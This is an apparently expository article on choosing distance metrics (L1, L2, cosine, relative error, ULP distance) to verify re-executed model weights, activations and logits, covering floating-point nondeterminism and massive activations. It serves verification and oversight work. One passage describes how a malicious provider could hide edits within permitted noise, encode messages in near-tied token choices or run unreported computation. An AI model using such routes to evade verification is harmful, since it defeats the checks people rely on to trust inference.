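# Distance metrics for comparing re-executed weights, activations and logits

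## Why an honest re-run differs, and what a distance has to tell apart

Re-execution means running a claimed computation again from the same inputs to compare the results. In machine learning, verifiers can use it to check whether a company that sells access to a neural network ran the network it advertises, or whether a state that agreed to limits on AI development keeps to them. To compare the results, they need a distance metric, a rule that takes two sets of numbers and returns a single number for how far apart they are. They can choose from many metrics, and the choice matters because two correct runs of a large network often disagree in their last digits.

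A provider might sell answers from a published language model and claim to have run exactly that model on a given prompt. The model's weights are the numbers that training produced. Each layer of the network passes a vector of numbers, its activations, to the next. The model uses the final layer's output vector, the last hidden state, to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws a token from them. A verifier with the same weights can feed the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model and look at the numbers that come out.

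Providers are worth checking because they can save money by secretly serving a smaller model, and because they can make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. The paper also cites vendors of Kimi K2, some of whom reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of tool use.

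On real hardware, two correct runs of the same specification can differ numerically because of rounding and the order of operations. Because of this honest noise, a mismatch does not prove that the provider changed something. With exact arithmetic it would, and the verifier could just compare bits.

### Why the order of additions matters

A GPU, the type of chip that runs most neural networks, stores numbers in floating point, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. Each number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its scale and mantissa bits that hold its digits:

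value = (−1)^sign × (1 + mantissa fraction) × 2^(exponent − bias)

The leading 1 takes up no storage, and the bias is a constant that lets the exponent field represent negative powers. Formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. The bit counts and ranges below follow *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how each format represents 257.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | 257 becomes |
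|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 257 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 257 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 256 |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | about 448 | 256 |

Language models commonly run in bf16, which has the range of fp32 but only seven mantissa bits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The value 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is zero, which is 256. So in bf16:

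(256 + 1) − 256 = 256 − 256 = 0

(256 − 256) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Both answers are correct under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, because it specifies how each operation rounds but leaves the order of operations to the programmer. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result.

Real GPU programs reduce the problem by adding in fp32 and rounding to bf16 only when they store the result, but a difference in the last fp32 bit can still change the rounded value. Badash and colleagues computed the dot product of the fp16 vectors (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) on two GPUs. The true answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returns 0.

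### Where honest noise comes from

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and the order of that sum changes for ordinary reasons. A kernel, a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, splits long sums among the chip's cores, and the software chooses the kernel and the split based on the shape of the input. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with four terms. If a request runs alone, two cores compute a + b and c + d, and the kernel then adds the halves. In a batch of four requests, each core takes whole rows and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. A customer's results therefore depend on how many other customers the server is handling. Tensor parallelism, which divides a layer's weights among several GPUs, has a similar effect. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang,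 Ding et al., 2025) traces it to the layers in which each GPU holds only part of a sum, so changing the number of GPUs regroups the terms. Tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices, also differ between GPU generations, and a software update may introduce new kernels.

The differences can be large enough for a user to notice. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, so sampling adds no randomness. In bf16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in a benchmark produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types among the A100, L40S and H100. On a single GPU, changing only the make-up of the batches caused up to 25% of paired runs to differ. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me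 Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32.

Activations also differ between honest re-runs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured the relative L2 error of hidden states, the length of the difference between two vectors divided by the length of the reference vector. On the same type of GPU, updating CUDA, NVIDIA's software toolkit, from version 11.8 to 12.1 shifted the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1–5%. A verifier who expects honest noise only in the sixth decimal place would wrongly accuse an honest provider that had updated CUDA.

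Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that this noise comes from changes in the batch. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the order of summation to thread scheduling, that is, to which core finishes first. If they were right, no record of the original run could help a verifier reproduce it. But multiplying the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gives the same bits every time, and the forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation whose order depends on which core finishes first. In the article's demonstration, the first row of a matrix product changes by as much as 1,669 when it is computed with the other 2,047 rows instead of alone, though single products there reach a million. The server computes a fixed function of all the requests it handles at once, but the results look random to a customer who sees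 only one request. Karvonen and colleagues cite the company's finding that 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model yielded 80 different answers.

Cankaya's measurements support Thinking Machines' account. The only truly random results he found were in models with integer weights, where certain kernels use atomic addition, whose result depends on the order in which values arrive. Switching to another kernel for the same model removed the randomness.

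### What the verifier is looking for

The verifier tries to distinguish this noise from deliberate changes to the weights, precision, prompt, training data or sampling that the specification does not allow. Experimenters use a fairly small set of such changes.

- They substitute another model, often a smaller one or a variant with further training.
- They quantize the weights, which means storing each in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, or they quantize the key-value cache, the store of intermediate results that saves the model from processing earlier text again.
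- They alter the prompt.
- They raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, or they use a random seed other than the agreed one.
- In training, they skip steps or change the data or settings of some steps.

Of these edits, quantizing the weights changes every activation, but changing the temperature or seed affects only which tokens are sampled. When the verifier runs the finished text through the model, the activations and logits are then the same as they would be for an honest provider, so a metric on activations cannot detect a sampling change, however sensitive it is.

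A useful metric must stay small under honest noise, across all the hardware and software the specification permits, and grow when someone edits the computation. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A metric that always returns zero is perfectly stable, and a bit-equality check detects nearly any change, including a new GPU. Cankaya's experiments give some reason to hope that one metric can do both. Number format and quantization had the largest effect on the outputs, followed by attention kernel and GPU type, with batch size and tensor parallelism last. He calls this ranking rough and gives no figures for it, and the 1–5% shift from a software update alone shows how large honest differences can be.

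### Thresholds and how to score them

To judge runs by distance, the verifier sets a threshold and flags every run above it. In an invented example, five honest runs have relative L2 errors of 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.3%, 1.5% and 2.0%, and five edited runs have errors of 1.8%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. A threshold of 2.5% flags four of the edited runs and no honest ones. Lowering it to 1.6% flags all five edited runs, but also the honest run at 2.0%. The false positive rate, which is the share of honest runs flagged, is then 20%.

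Separation is the smallest score among the edited runs divided by the largest score among the honest runs. A single threshold can divide the two groups without error only if separation exceeds 1. Here it is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9, so no such threshold exists. Without the edited run at 1.8%, separation would be 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5, and any threshold between 2% and 3% would work.

AUC, the area under the curve, is a less strict measure. The curve plots the share of edits caught against the share of honest runs flagged as the threshold moves through all its values. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen edited run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. In the example, the edited run scores higher in 24 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect detection would give 1.

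The same data can give an AUC of 0.96, which looks excellent, and a separation that means no threshold classifies every run correctly. Separation depends on the two most extreme runs, so further runs can lower it but never raise it, and a high value from a few runs deserves some suspicion. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones no verifier would use. Karvonen and colleagues therefore report it at a false positive rate of 1%, since false accusations may be harmful. That rate still means 100 wrong flags in every 10,000 honest answers, and five honest runs are too few to estimate it.

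The threshold has to come from honest runs on trusted hardware. Karvonen and colleagues let the verifier pool such runs from several acceptable set-ups, such as different GPU types, and flag only what falls outside the pooled range. A wider pool raises the threshold, so a small edit is more likely to go undetected.

### When no distance is needed

A verifier who can reproduce the order of every addition does not need a distance metric, because they can check whether the two results match bit for bit. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that this is possible under conditions that a cooperative provider can often meet.

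Thinking Machines' remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A request's result then doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch, provided the hardware and software stay the same. These kernels are also slower, though estimates of how much vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that such kernels reduced serving throughput by up to 74%. Their own system keeps the fast standard kernels and pads each batch to one fixed size during text generation, so the kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. Its guarantee explicitly excludes other hardware, kernel versions, number formats and degrees of tensor parallelism.

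*EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) describes a commercial service built on exact replay. An operator runs the model with a prescribed GPU type, driver and software image, publishes a cryptographic hash of the output, and forfeits a deposit if re-execution produces different bytes. All hashes matched in 10,000 runs of a 1,000-prompt benchmark on two H100 machines, and also in a test that varied the batch size by 20%. The reported added latency was about 1.8%. These figures come from the company that developed the service. Faulty memory caused mismatches during testing until the team made sure that error correction was on.

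Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, asked how much a provider must record if it changes nothing in its software. With unmodified inference engines he obtained an L2 distance of exactly zero between repeated runs, provided that the verifier knew five things:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights in the format that the provider deployed
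- the division of the model among GPUs
- all software versions, including custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass

The first four seldom change, and the last adds one integer per step. The kernels must also avoid atomic additions.

The verifier may not need the same GPU. Badash and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's tensor cores round and accumulate, and reproduced products of 4096 × 4096 matrices bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Cankaya similarly emulated whole transformer layers and found no mismatch among 71 million intermediate values in the attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model. Other groups rewrite the kernels instead. Zhang and colleagues obtain identical bits for any degree of tensor parallelism by computing all sums in one fixed tree order, and Cooper and colleagues obtain them for the linear layers on three GPU generations. Cooper and colleagues did not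 change the attention kernel, and in one of their tests a difference of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the first attention layer grew through the network until it changed one token out of 381,426.

Exactness has a large statistical advantage because a single mismatch is enough to expose misreporting. Cankaya calculates that randomly checking 3,200 sequences would have a 96% chance of exposing a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. With a threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, the same checks would produce about 32 false alarms from honest records alone.

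### Why verifiers still measure distances

The conditions for exact replay are often not met. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real deployments mix GPU types, inference engines and custom kernels, and because customers want to compare providers that share no set-up. A provider may also have no record of its batch sizes or refuse to disclose its kernels. The emulators are still at an early stage. Cankaya's covers NVIDIA chips and models without expert routing, but not training, where some common kernels for the backward pass (the step that computes how to adjust the weights) rely on atomic additions.

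Bit equality also doesn't measure how large a difference is. In the EigenAI tests, runs on an A100 and an H100 never matched, although their logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. A hash comparison cannot distinguish that mismatch from one caused by the provider swapping the model. Published checks such as TOPLOC and DiFR depend on a distance's ability to make this distinction.

Accepting small differences between runs weakens security, and the advocates of exact replay have a strong case on this point. Badash and colleagues object that no one has shown "small enough" differences to be harmless when the provider is malicious, since it could shape its changes to stay within the permitted noise. Cankaya describes what a provider might hide there, such as messages encoded in the choice between tokens with nearly equal scores, or extra computation in batch entries that it never reports. An experiment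 that separates honest runs from a crudely quantized model does not answer this objection, because the quantized model was not designed to pass the check.

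## What algebra shows about norms and cosine similarity

Algebra can predict, before anyone runs an experiment, how some common metrics respond to small errors. Let x be the reference vector, y the re-executed one and e = y − x their difference, with d entries each. A verifier comparing matrices or larger tensors can treat all the entries as one long vector. Three norms measure the length of e:

- L1 norm: |e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_d|, the sum of the absolute errors
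- L2 norm, written ‖e‖: √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²), the ordinary Euclidean length
- L∞ norm: the largest |eᵢ|, or largest elementwise error

Two other metrics take the original vectors into account. In the second, x · y is the dot product.

- relative L2 error: ‖e‖ / ‖x‖
- cosine distance: 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), which is one minus the cosine of the angle between x and y

### How the norms grow with the size of a tensor

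Suppose rounding adds an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation s to every entry of a vector with d entries. The average absolute error per entry is about 0.8s, so the L1 norm of the error grows in proportion to d. The average squared error per entry is s², so the L2 norm is about s√d.

The largest error grows much more slowly, roughly as s√(2 ln d). *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* (2017) contains a short proof that the average largest error cannot be much higher. For s = 1 and any λ > 0, exp(λM) is at most the sum of exp(λx) over all d errors x, where M is the largest error. That sum averages d·exp(λ²/2), so taking logarithms shows that the average of M is at most (ln d)/λ + λ/2. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2 ln d), where it equals √(2 ln d). Counting negative errors as well replaces d with 2d, which changes the bound little.

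A typical hidden state has 4,096 entries, the width that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) lists for Llama 3 8B. A logit vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, for example 128,000.

| Metric | Growth | d = 4,096 | d = 128,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.8 s d | 3,270 s | 102,000 s | 31 |
| L2 | s √d | 64 s | 358 s | 5.6 |
| Largest error | s √(2 ln d) | 4.1 s | 4.8 s | 1.2 |

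The last row is slightly too high at these sizes, where the true averages are nearer 3.8s and 4.6s.

Thresholds on the raw norms therefore do not carry over from one tensor to another. A verifier might set an L2 threshold of 128s on hidden states, twice the honest noise. The same threshold would flag nearly every honest run if applied to logits with the same noise per entry. A threshold of 716s, twice the honest noise on the logits, would miss errors in the hidden states 11 times as large as the honest noise there.

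Dividing the L1 norm by d or the L2 norm by √d corrects for size, but tensors also differ in the scale of their entries and in precision. *DGET10* (2006), a test routine in the standard linear-algebra library LAPACK, corrects for all three. It compares matrices A and B by computing norm(A − B) / (norm(A) × M × EPS), where M is the number of rows and EPS is the relative rounding error of the number format.

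Real rounding errors are not independent, because an error in an early layer spreads to many entries of later ones. This dependence does not affect the averages of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that the upper bound on the maximum also holds without independence. Correlation can only lower the average maximum, which would be 0.8s for a vector of any length if every entry had the same error.

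### What cosine distance measures

To see what cosine distance responds to, split the error into a part along x and a part p perpendicular to x, so that e = ax + p for some number a. Then y = (1 + a)x + p, and

x · y = (1 + a)‖x‖²

‖y‖² = (1 + a)²‖x‖² + ‖p‖²

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cosine = 1 / √(1 + t²), where t = ‖p‖ / ((1 + a)‖x‖)

For small t this is about 1 − t²/2. If a is also small,

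cosine distance ≈ ‖p‖² / (2‖x‖²)

So cosine distance is about half the squared perpendicular error divided by the squared norm. The error along x does not appear in this formula. If y = 1.05x, every entry is wrong by 5% and the relative L2 error is 5%, but the cosine distance is exactly zero. This is a serious problem for logits, because multiplying them all by 1.05 changes the token probabilities.

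Cosine distance is also quadratic in small errors. A perpendicular error of 1% gives a distance of 0.00005, and one of 0.1% gives 0.0000005. Cosine similarity can therefore make errors look smaller than they are, since a similarity of 0.999 corresponds to a relative error of about 4.5%. The 1–5% shift that Cankaya measured in hidden states after a CUDA update would, if perpendicular, give a similarity between 0.99995 and 0.99875.

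When noise is equally likely to point in any direction, on average only 1/d of its squared length lies along x. The cosine distance is then about half the square of the relative L2 error, and the two metrics rank runs almost identically. Squaring turns a separation of 3 into 9 but hardly changes AUC, which depends only on the ranking. A large separation in cosine distance is therefore less impressive than an equal separation in relative L2 error.

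Some tests of numerical software make the cosine check sensitive to scale. *test group gemm flashinfer*, from the open-source machine learning compiler Apache TVM, replaces the cosine with 2(x · y) / (‖x‖² + ‖y‖²). One minus this score equals ‖x − y‖² / (‖x‖² + ‖y‖²), which includes the error along x. For y = 1.05x it is about 0.0012, whereas one minus the cosine is zero. An accuracy check from Huawei (2025) keeps the cosine and adds conditions on a divergence between the two sets of values and on the ratio of their L1 norms minus one. The code sets only an upper limit on this last quantity and doesn't take its absolute value, so the condition detects a vector that has grown but not one that has shrunk.

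### One large entry among 4,096

So far we have assumed that the noise is about equally large in every entry. Activations in language models often violate this assumption, because a few entries are far larger than the rest and floating-point rounding errors grow with the size of the number. For example, a vector with 4,095 entries of 1 and one outlier of 1,000 has a squared norm of 1,000,000 + 4,095 = 1,004,095 and a norm of about 1,002.

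In the honest re-run, rounding moves the outlier from 1,000 to 1,004 and leaves the other entries unchanged. The bf16 numbers next to 1,000 are 996 and 1,004, so this is the smallest change the format allows. In the edited run, the outlier is correct, but four of the ordinary entries change from 1 to −1. Each is wrong by 2, so the L2 norm of the difference is √(4 × 2²) = 4, the same as in the honest run.

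In the edited run, each sign flip lowers the dot product by 2 and leaves the norm unchanged, so the cosine distance is exactly 8 / 1,004,095, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶. In the honest run, the outlier supplies 99.6% of the squared norm, so x points almost exactly along the outlier's axis, and changing the outlier mostly changes the vector's length. Only about 0.4% of the squared error of 16, or 0.065, is perpendicular to x, so the cosine distance is about 0.065 / (2 × 1,004,095), or 3 × 10⁻⁸.

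The last column of the table repeats the edit on a vector in which the outlier is also 1.

| Metric | Honest noise | Edit | Edit without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| L2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest error | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Relative L2 error | 0.40% | 0.40% | 6.25% |
| Cosine similarity to four decimals | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Cosine distance | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |

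No L2 threshold can separate the first two runs, and a threshold on the largest error would flag the honest run before the edited one. The cosine similarities are identical to four decimals, although the distances differ about 250-fold.

The outlier's rounding step is 4, twice the error from a sign flip, so honest noise can be as large as the edit. The outlier also inflates the norm of x, which makes the edit look relatively small. Without the outlier, the same four sign flips give a relative L2 error of 6.25%, and the cosine distance is 245 times larger. Even if honest noise then moved every entry by 1/128, the bf16 step just above 1, its L2 norm would be only 0.5, an eighth of the edit's. Starting weights similarly dilute differences when a verifier compares trained weights instead of weight updates.

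Cosine distance has a 250-fold advantage here because x has a single outlier, so the honest error lies almost along x. This doesn't show that cosine distance is reliable when there are outliers. If a second entry is also 1,000 and rounding again moves only one of them to 1,004, the vector turns noticeably and the honest cosine distance rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The edited one is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the gap shrinks to twofold. With one outlier but random errors of 1/128 in all the ordinary entries, the gap is about 50-fold. The score from the Apache TVM test lacks the advantage altogether because it counts the error along x, and it gives about 8 × 10⁻⁶ for both runs.

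### Outliers in real language models

Real models can have larger outliers than the one in this example. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In a hidden state of Llama 2 7B, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. In Mixtral 8x7B, the largest was 7,100 and the median 0.3. Neighbouring bf16 numbers near 2,622 are 16 apart, so the smallest change that rounding can make to the stored value is 80 times the median.

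There is usually more than one massive activation. In all three models that the team examined most closely, the massive activations were in two fixed channels, which are positions in the vector that stay the same from token to token. This is closer to the less favourable version of the example.

Later surveys found outliers in many newer models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports them in all 12 open models tested. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 text samples through 24 models from eight families, and 20 of the models met Sun and colleagues' definition. The largest activation ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Size alone does not explain the range. Qwen3-32B peaked at 35,328, but a Qwen3 model of similar total size that sends each token through only some of its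 parameters peaked at 1,512. In one family, the peak rose from 7,648 to 10,240 as training went on. A raw threshold tuned on one model may therefore be far off for another, or even for a later version of the same model.

A verifier can avoid some outliers by choosing which activations to compare. In the models that Sun and colleagues studied, massive activations occurred at only a few tokens, mainly the first token and punctuation, and shrank in the last few layers. Skipping those tokens or comparing only the last hidden state would avoid most of them. But Chen and colleagues found that activations in the Gemma and Qwen3.5 models often peak in later layers. Milder outliers also recur across many tokens. Sun and colleagues found these in 10 channels of Llama 2 7B and 25 channels of the 13B version, none of which had massive activations.

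These studies measured the size of activations, not the differences between runs. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) offers closer evidence because it checked how well its activation vectors from Gemma 2 models could be reproduced. Vectors computed in bf16 and fp32 had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.999994. In the 27-billion-parameter model's least similar pair, one channel out of several thousand accounted for 97.6% of the difference. In the corresponding pairs for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, no channel accounted for more than 7%. One entry can therefore dominate in practice, as it does in the worked example, but this evidence is one pair of vectors from one model, and it compares two number formats rather than two runs of the same specification.

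The study also found that the fifth decimal of the cosine was noise on one type of accelerator, and that the fourth was noise between two types. The sign flips in the example change the cosine by 0.000008, which would be too small to distinguish from noise in either case.

### A published noise floor for cosine similarity

Any cosine similarity needs to be compared with the value that noise alone would produce. Varshney (2026) makes this argument in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* for interpretability, the study of what a model's activations represent. Researchers estimate a "refusal direction" by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. To check whether quantization preserves the direction, they compute it in the original and quantized models and report the cosine between the two directions.

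Each estimate depends on the sample of prompts, so two estimates from the same unmodified model also disagree. Suppose there are n prompts of each kind, the true averages are a distance δ apart, and activations vary by σ per channel within each kind. Splitting the prompts into two halves gives two estimates, each with noise of variance 4σ²/n per channel. Their dot product averages δ², because the noise in the two halves is independent. The squared length of each averages δ² + 4dσ²/n. Dividing one by the other gives

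expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ

Varshney calls this value the noise floor. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 256 prompts of each kind, ρ ranged from 33 to 61 across layers, and the floor ranged from 0.978 to 0.994. An earlier paper reported a cosine of 0.996 as evidence that the refusal direction survives quantization, but it did not give n. With enough prompts, sampling noise alone would leave a cosine above 0.996, so readers cannot interpret the figure without n.

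In his own test, with 89 prompts of each kind, the cosine between the original and the quantized direction was 0.9999 for 8-bit weights and 0.9647 for 4-bit weights. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 over random splits. The 4-bit result is more than two standard deviations below that, so he concludes that quantization rotated the direction. For 8-bit weights he reports only that he detected no rotation, which does not show that there was none. He simulated the quantization and tested only one small model.

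The formula does not apply to re-execution, because both runs use the same inputs and the choice of prompts adds no sampling noise. The analogous floor is the measured distance between two honest runs. Varshney also recommends reporting the floor next to every similarity and pairing any metric that ignores scale with one that is sensitive to scale. These two recommendations carry over more directly.

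### Remedies

The easiest improvement is to compute the metric in double precision (fp64). In fp32, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so subtracting the cosine from 1 cannot give a distance of 3 × 10⁻⁸. In bf16, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so even the edit without the outlier, with a cosine of exactly 1 − 1/512, would round to 1. In fp16, the square of the outlier, a million, is too large to represent. A verifier can also scale x and y to length 1 and take half the squared L2 norm of their difference, which equals the cosine distance and avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. These steps make the small distances visible, but they do not reduce the outlier's influence.

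Scaling each channel separately can change cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five channels often dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in four older language models. In one layer of XLNet, a single channel out of 768 supplied 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. The dominant channels were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. Subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation made the similarities agree better with human judgements of word meaning. However, the study compared different words, not two runs on the same input.

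For re-execution, the natural scale is the size of honest errors in each channel. In the example, this divides errors in the outlier's channel by 4 and all others by 1/128. The honest run then scores 1, each sign flip counts as 256, and the edited run scores 512. But the verifier must estimate thousands of scales from honest runs, and a channel that happened to vary little in those runs may later cause false alarms. One scale per channel is also too crude for massive activations, which appear at only some tokens. A scale wide enough for the first token could hide an edit to the same channel at any other token.

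Clipping is simpler. If the verifier caps every activation at 10 before comparing, the honest run in the example has an error of zero and the edited run has a relative L2 error of about 6%. However, an edit that changes the outlier from 1,000 to 20 also gives an error of zero, because both values are capped at 10, and such an edit could matter a great deal. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set massive activations to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose from 5 to 26,000,000 for Mistral 7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 for Phi-4. Replacing the activations with their average values made almost no difference in most models, which suggests that small errors in them are harmless and large ones may not be. A verifier who clips should therefore check the outliers separately with a loose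 tolerance. Random projection, which some activation checks use to shorten vectors, can't replace clipping because it roughly preserves L2 lengths, including the outlier's contribution.

Each metric and each kind of tensor also needs its own floor, measured from honest runs. *Evaluating Numerical Accuracy in Mixed-Precision Computing by Dual-Delta Testing* (Xie, 2026) shows how misleading a floor from another tensor can be. Xie multiplied random fp16 matrices on a GPU and a CPU and compared both results with an fp64 calculation. Each result's score was its largest error, after dividing every error by one plus the size of the correct entry. When each entry was a sum of 128 products, both devices had an average error of 0.00046. With 4,096 products per entry, the CPU's error was almost unchanged, but the GPU's rose to 0.031, about 65 times the CPU's. The gap was caused by a default PyTorch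 setting that lets the GPU add in lower precision, and it disappeared when the setting was switched off.

So the noise per entry, s, can depend on the size of the tensor and on a software default, and the scaling rules for the norms do not predict this dependence. Measuring the floor avoids that problem, but it does not fix a metric that responds to the wrong entries. In the worked example, the measured L2 floor would be 4, the same as the L2 norm of the edit.

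## What the number format shows about relative error and units in the last place

Rounding errors grow with the size of the number, so an obvious way to deal with outliers is to divide each entry's error by the entry itself. If x is now the reference value of a single entry and y the re-executed value, the elementwise relative error is

|y − x| / |x|

In the example with the outlier, rounding 1,000 to 1,004 gives a relative error of 0.4%, and flipping a 1 to −1 gives 200%. The two runs had the same L2 error, but the edit's relative error is 500 times that of the honest noise.

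The formula fails when x is zero and gives huge values when x is close to zero. Testing software therefore usually combines a relative tolerance, rtol, with an absolute one, atol. In PyTorch's *torch.testing*, the testing module of a widely used machine learning library, the function assert_close accepts an entry if

|y − x| ≤ atol + rtol × |x|

The rtol term sets the limit for large entries, and the atol term sets it for entries near zero. A tensor passes only if every entry passes. For bf16, the default values are rtol = 0.016 and atol = 0.00001.

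### Counting the steps between two numbers

Another approach is to count the representable steps between two numbers, which gives their ULP distance. A unit in the last place, or ULP, is the gap between a floating-point number and its neighbour in the same format.

A program can find this distance with one subtraction. The exponent bits come before the mantissa bits, so the bit patterns of positive numbers, read as ordinary integers, are in the same order as the numbers themselves. In bf16:

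| Number | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Read as an integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10001000 | 1111010 | 17,530 |
| 1,004 | 0 | 10001000 | 1111011 | 17,531 |
| 1,020 | 0 | 10001000 | 1111111 | 17,535 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 10001001 | 0000000 | 17,536 |

At 1,020 the mantissa is full, so adding 1 to the bit pattern, read as an integer, carries into the exponent. The count therefore continues without a gap across powers of two. This is why *In-depth* (Dawson, 2012), a programmer's guide to comparing floating-point numbers, gets the distance between two numbers by subtracting their integers.

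Negative numbers need an extra step because their integers run the wrong way: a larger integer means a more negative number. PyTorch's *gtest_assert_float_eq.h*, test code that originated at Google, puts both signs on one scale. It works on fp32, but the same mapping for bf16 takes the integer k formed by the 15 bits after the sign and computes

- 32,768 + k for a positive number
- 32,768 − k for a negative number

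Positive and negative zero both become 32,768. The number 1 becomes 49,024 and −1 becomes 16,512, so they are 32,512 steps apart. Dawson instead rejects any pair of nonzero numbers with different signs, because he thinks counting steps across zero makes no sense.

When bit patterns are read as integers, positive infinity is one above the largest finite number. In fp16, a verifier who only subtracted these integers would treat an overflow from 65,504 to infinity as the smallest nonzero error.

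### Three pairs of bf16 numbers

The table applies these measures to three pairs of numbers, with the first number of each pair as the reference. Honest rounding can produce either 1,000 or 1,004, and either 0.00001 or 0. The change from 1 to −1 is the edit from the earlier example.

| Measure | 1,000 and 1,004 | 0.00001 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 4 | 0.00001 | 2 |
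| Relative error | 0.4% | 100% | 200% |
| ULP distance in bf16 | 1 | 14,120 | 32,512 |
| ULP distance in fp32 | 65,536 | 925,368,320 | 2,130,706,432 |
| Difference ÷ bf16 spacing at the larger magnitude | 1 | 168 | 256 |
| PyTorch's default bf16 test | pass | pass | fail |

The absolute difference is larger for the rounding of 1,000 than for the edit. Relative error and ULP distance are largest for the edit, but only by a factor of about two, because both are also very high for the harmless difference between 0.00001 and 0. If rounding had turned 0.00001 into −0.00001, the relative error would have been 200%, the same as for the edit. The combined test accepts both honest pairs and rejects the edit, but the second pair passes only narrowly, since its difference is 0.00001 and the limit is about 0.0000102.

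ULP distance is large near zero because floating-point numbers are densest there. About half of all positive bf16 numbers lie between 0 and 1.

The fp32 row shows that a ULP count means nothing unless the format is known. A bf16 number is an fp32 number whose last 16 bits are zero, so each bf16 step equals 2^16 = 65,536 fp32 steps. The numbers 1,000 and 1,004 are therefore one step apart in bf16 and 65,536 apart in fp32, while in fp16 they are 8 apart. The Google code accepts differences of up to 4 ULPs, so the two would pass as bf16 numbers but fail by a wide margin if the verifier converted them to fp32 before comparing. A comment in the code justifies the limit on the grounds that a single operation is off by at most half a ULP, but each entry of a matrix product takes thousands of operations.

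The phrase "differ by n ULPs" has two meanings in testing software. The numerical library NumPy has one test that counts the steps between two numbers and another that divides their difference by the spacing at the larger magnitude. The table's fifth row uses the second method, which is really a relative error in different units. For 0.00001 and 0 it gives 168, while counting steps gives 14,120. In bf16 this score can never exceed 510, because two numbers differ by at most twice the larger magnitude, and that magnitude is at most 255 spacings.

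### Competing definitions of a ULP

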